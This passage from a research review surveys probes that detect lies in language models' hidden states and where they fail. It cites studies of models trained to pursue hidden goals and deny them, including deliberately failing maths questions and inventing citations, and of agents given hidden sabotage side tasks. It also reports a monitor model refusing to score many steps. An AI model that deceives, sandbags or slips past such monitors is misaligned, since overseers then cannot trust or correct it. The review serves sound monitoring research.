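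Their method also appends a question to the conversation and has the model process it with two different answers, which probably takes more compute than the probe does. The researchers still estimate that their probes need orders of magnitude less compute than having another language model read the transcript. The designs therefore differ mainly in how many labels they need and how much work they leave for people.

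### One probe trained on one kind of lie

Some results make a single probe look easy to train. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5 1.5B for honest answers and lies about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A linear probe trained on any one subject scored a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on the other two.

But every lie in this test came from the same roleplay prompt, which began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that only detected the game would also have scored 1.000. When Nyoma changed both the model and the way of prompting lies, the average AUROC was 0.821, so something may be shared beyond the template.

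Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, changed the kind of lie. They trained small probes on four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies used for training were answers about simple facts, which the models gave because a system prompt told them to deceive. With full access to the hidden states and the most training data, the probes averaged 0.99 on new statements of this kind.

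The probes averaged only 0.67 on other kinds of lie. In one, a model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful intention. In another, it chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. The probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral on this second kind, no better than guessing. The score for Llama fell least when the model misdescribed itself in a persuasion game, where the system prompt could again tell it to lie. This suggests the probes had partly learned to detect the effect of such an instruction.

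Training the probes on more examples of one kind of lie made them slightly worse at detecting other kinds. Results on the other kinds held steady up to about 560 examples and then declined, while results on the training kind kept improving. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra data helped the probes fit details specific to the training kind.

Probes can also transfer better from one kind of lie to another than in the reverse direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies.

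The directions for the two settings had a cosine of about 0.5, far above the 0.011 expected by chance, so they probably share a component. This fits the view that models have both general and specific signals. Instructed lies are easier to collect because the instruction supplies the label, whereas Luikham needed another language model to label the spontaneous ones. The study covers only one model and uses scenarios written by a language model.

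### A separate probe for each kind of lie

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for matching probes to particular kinds of deception. They attached honest and dishonest system prompts to the same simple facts and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to tell which prompt the model had received. Some prompts called for deception in general, while others described a specific kind, such as concealment or dishonesty under pressure. The researchers then tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive answers:

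| How the researchers chose the probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts about honesty and deception | 0.689 |
| The best single probe on a small validation set | 0.721 |
| The best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

They picked the specialised probes after seeing the test results, and with 23 pairs of specialised prompts to choose from, the best score on each dataset would look good partly by luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching also helps when the kind of deception is known beforehand, but 0.797 is best read as an upper limit for this set of probes.

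The largest gain came on questions from the MASK benchmark where the model knows the fact but has a reason to lie. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe trained with prompts about pressure had 0.697. Probes trained directly on labelled examples from each dataset did far better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So labels from the task itself helped much more than a well-chosen prompt, but researchers don't have these labels for tasks that nobody can check.

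In a separate comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompt explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the topic and structure of the training facts explained only 2.5%. For lies, the reason for the deception may matter more than the subject, so using one probe per school subject would be the wrong way to divide the monitoring.

Running all the probes on every statement would also create too many false alarms. If 20 probes each flagged 1% of honest statements independently, together they would flag about 18%. In the invented example, that is roughly 178,000 honest statements instead of 9,800. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only 0.05% of honest statements, so it would miss more lies.

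The monitor therefore has to recognise the task and choose the right probe. It could compare a new hidden state with those from each training task. If the state is too far from all of them, the monitor could send the case to a person. Recognising tasks may be fairly easy, since most tasks formed separate clusters in Azizian and colleagues' map of hidden states.

Recognising a new kind of falsehood on a familiar task is harder. Ribeiro and colleagues' probe for single-edit bugs failed on programs that models had written for the same benchmark. A check based only on the benchmark would still have allowed the probe to be used on those programs.

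### One probe trained on 28 collections of falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues built the largest test so far of a single probe trained on varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations from 28 collections, and half of the conversations end in a knowing falsehood. In nearly all the conversations, the text itself or common knowledge is enough to show whether the final reply is false, so the same labels work for any competent model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

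About three quarters of the conversations take an example from an existing dataset and add a follow-up question. A model might give a false answer, and the user then asks, "Did you answer accurately?" The conversation counts as dishonest if the model replies "Yes" and as honest if it replies "No", even though the first answer was false in both cases. A probe therefore cannot do well just by recognising that the first answer was false.

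The researchers tested four kinds of probe in SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent uses tools to do a task for a user. In half of the 700 runs per model, hidden instructions also told the agent to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's score when the reply was "No." with its score when the reply was "Yes."

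They counted every step from the start of the side task onwards as positive and every earlier step as negative, even when the agent had hidden instructions. Otherwise, a probe could have succeeded by detecting the instructions.

For Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. The scores were also close in BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks, at 0.980 and 0.976. But at a 1% false-alarm rate in BashArena, the probe caught 73% of the positive steps, while the text monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 35%.

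These figures depend on a threshold that the researchers set using honest steps from the same test. A company could do the same only if it had honest examples of the task.

### More data and larger probes

Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 conversations raised the AUROC in SHADE-Arena for all four probe designs on each of the three largest models. Eleven of the twelve gains were at most 0.026, and three were small enough to be due to chance. Small gains can still matter when the AUROC is already close to 1. A probe that went from 0.980 to 0.987 would rank about a third fewer pairs wrongly.

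The researchers found less benefit from variety when they kept the amount of data fixed. With 6,000 conversations, training on several collections often beat training on one, usually by less than 0.05 AUROC. With 39,000, training on 28 collections instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This could mean many kinds of falsehood share a signal that even a narrow dataset reveals. It could also mean the collections are less varied than they seem, since most use the same kind of follow-up question.

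The effect of probe size depended on the model. Two designs read only the last token of the reply. The other two also combined information across the tokens of the final exchange, one by summarising how their hidden states vary together and the other with a small transformer. The table shows how many positive steps each caught in SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Probe | Parameters for Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
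|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 43,014 | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| Small neural network, last token | 11.0 million | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Summary across tokens | 5.5 million | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Small transformer across tokens | 8.1 million | 29.9% | 61.2% |

On Kimi K3, the two probes that read more tokens were much better, even though the neural network that read only the last token had more parameters than either of them. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe was best. On new conversations from FIBS itself, with Qwen3.5-397B, the two multi-token probes scored 0.997 and 0.998, while single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925. So a large advantage on familiar data does not guarantee one on a new task.

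Probe performance also depended on the monitored model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 14% of the positive steps on Qwen3.5-2B and 73% on Qwen3.5-397B.

### Falsehoods that the conversation does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that a reader could not identify from the conversation. The training labels came almost entirely from conversations that a reader could judge, so this test comes closest to measuring generalization from checkable to uncheckable claims.

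In one test, a model answered an exam question the same way ten times. The researchers then gave it a hint that favoured another answer and asked whether it would have answered the same way without the hint. If the model had switched, a "Yes" was false even if the hint had sincerely changed its view of the right answer. This avoids a problem in some tests of sycophantic lying, where a switched answer may be sincere. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the transformer probe ranked these cases almost perfectly.

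Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. All four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This test is weaker evidence about lying than the one with hints, because a separate language model labeled which answers were false and the researchers assumed that the tested models had learned the truth in training.

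The hardest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Cooney, Africa and Irving had trained seven of them at the UK AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026). The table shows how well the transformer probe separated false denials from honest ones, and how many false denials it caught when it flagged at most 2% of honest ones. The last column compares the probabilities that the model admits or denies being untruthful when asked directly, without using a probe.

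| Hidden behaviour | Probe's AUROC | Caught by probe | Caught by model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers some customers to a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Praises work by apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
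| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Deliberately fails mathematics questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The probe caught a median of 40% of the false denials. With 40% caught and 2% false alarms, only 29% of the flags in the invented example would be right. The model's output probabilities did about as well, with a median of 39%. The signal therefore carries over to lies that a reader could not identify, but in this test the hidden states added little overall to the output probabilities.

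The model that steered customers towards a cloud company shows that the probe responds to more than wording. The model had this goal only when its system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. With free users, it behaved like the original model, so it was telling the truth when it denied having the goal. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the true denials to free users.

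The probe may have done poorly on the mathematics model because it missed the model's lies, or because the model didn't represent the denial as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues favour the second explanation. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when an example of the model's deliberate failure appeared earlier in the conversation, which supports their view. But if researchers treat a missed lie as evidence that the model had no contrary belief, they can excuse almost any failure of a detector. They need evidence of the model's beliefs from a source other than the detector.

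### When models learn to lie in training

Cooney and colleagues looked for such evidence in the models' reasoning and behaviour. One of their models had learned to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. When then asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

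In new situations like this, Qwen 3.5 27B used the gender assumption it was trained to make in 60% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%. The researchers found only limited evidence of such beliefs in seven earlier families of models trained to lie. When a detector doesn't flag those models as lying, the result may be correct rather than a failure.

They then compared detectors on lies that a prompt had asked for and on lies that came from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians:

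| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the failure came from the threshold, which the researchers set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. The probe on the reply still ranked trained lies fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but at that threshold it did little better than guessing.

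The kind of lie also affected detection. On the gender task, the probe on the reply and the classifier did poorly even when a prompt, rather than training, produced the lies. The "did you lie?" probe did well on those prompted lies, so its later drop in performance probably came from the training.

A language model that read the lying model's written reasoning detected lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed, which favoured this method. They conclude that current detectors might contribute to a wider audit but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

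Hollinsworth and colleagues' transformer probe did better on the same seven hidden behaviours. Its median AUROC against honest answers to control questions was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached 0.74 to 0.86 at the deeper layers. Reading more layers and tokens therefore explains at least 0.08 of the improvement, and the rest could come from the training data or other differences between the studies.

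The follow-up question may help explain why probes trained on FIBS transferred when others did not. It turns many tasks into the same judgement about whether the model has just been truthful. Poulis and colleagues similarly found that probes transferred better when the model was asked to assess each statement. On political questions, the follow-up improved every probe on the larger Qwen models. Goyal and colleagues instead probed the original reply, where each kind of lie may leave a different trace.

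The general signal would then come partly from asking the same question each time. This hardly matters for monitoring, since a monitor can use the same question on every task. But a direct comparison would require training the same probes on the same data with and without the question. The tests of FIBS probes on new kinds of falsehood mostly varied the question only after training.

### Larger models and closed models

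Most of this evidence comes from open models that are smaller and weaker than today's strongest. Nyoma's models had at most 7 billion parameters, Natarajan and colleagues' main results come from one with 9 billion, and Goyal and colleagues' largest had 72 billion. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested much larger models, up to Nemotron-3 Ultra, with 550 billion, and Kimi K3, but those are also open.

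Outside researchers can seldom test probes on closed models. Cooney and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model now well behind the frontier. With a result from only one model, we can't tell whether the model's capability, its training or the probe was responsible.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used recent closed models as text monitors, but safety filters interfered. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the positive steps from Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena and about 5% of the negative ones. Because the researchers counted refusals as flags, Opus had no usable threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well Opus could detect sabotage if it scored every step.

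Cooney and colleagues compared 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and found that all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. This gives some reason for optimism, but those models were lying because a prompt had led them to. For lies that came from training, the researchers tested only two closely related models, both with 27 billion parameters, so they could not tell whether these lies also become easier to detect as models improve.
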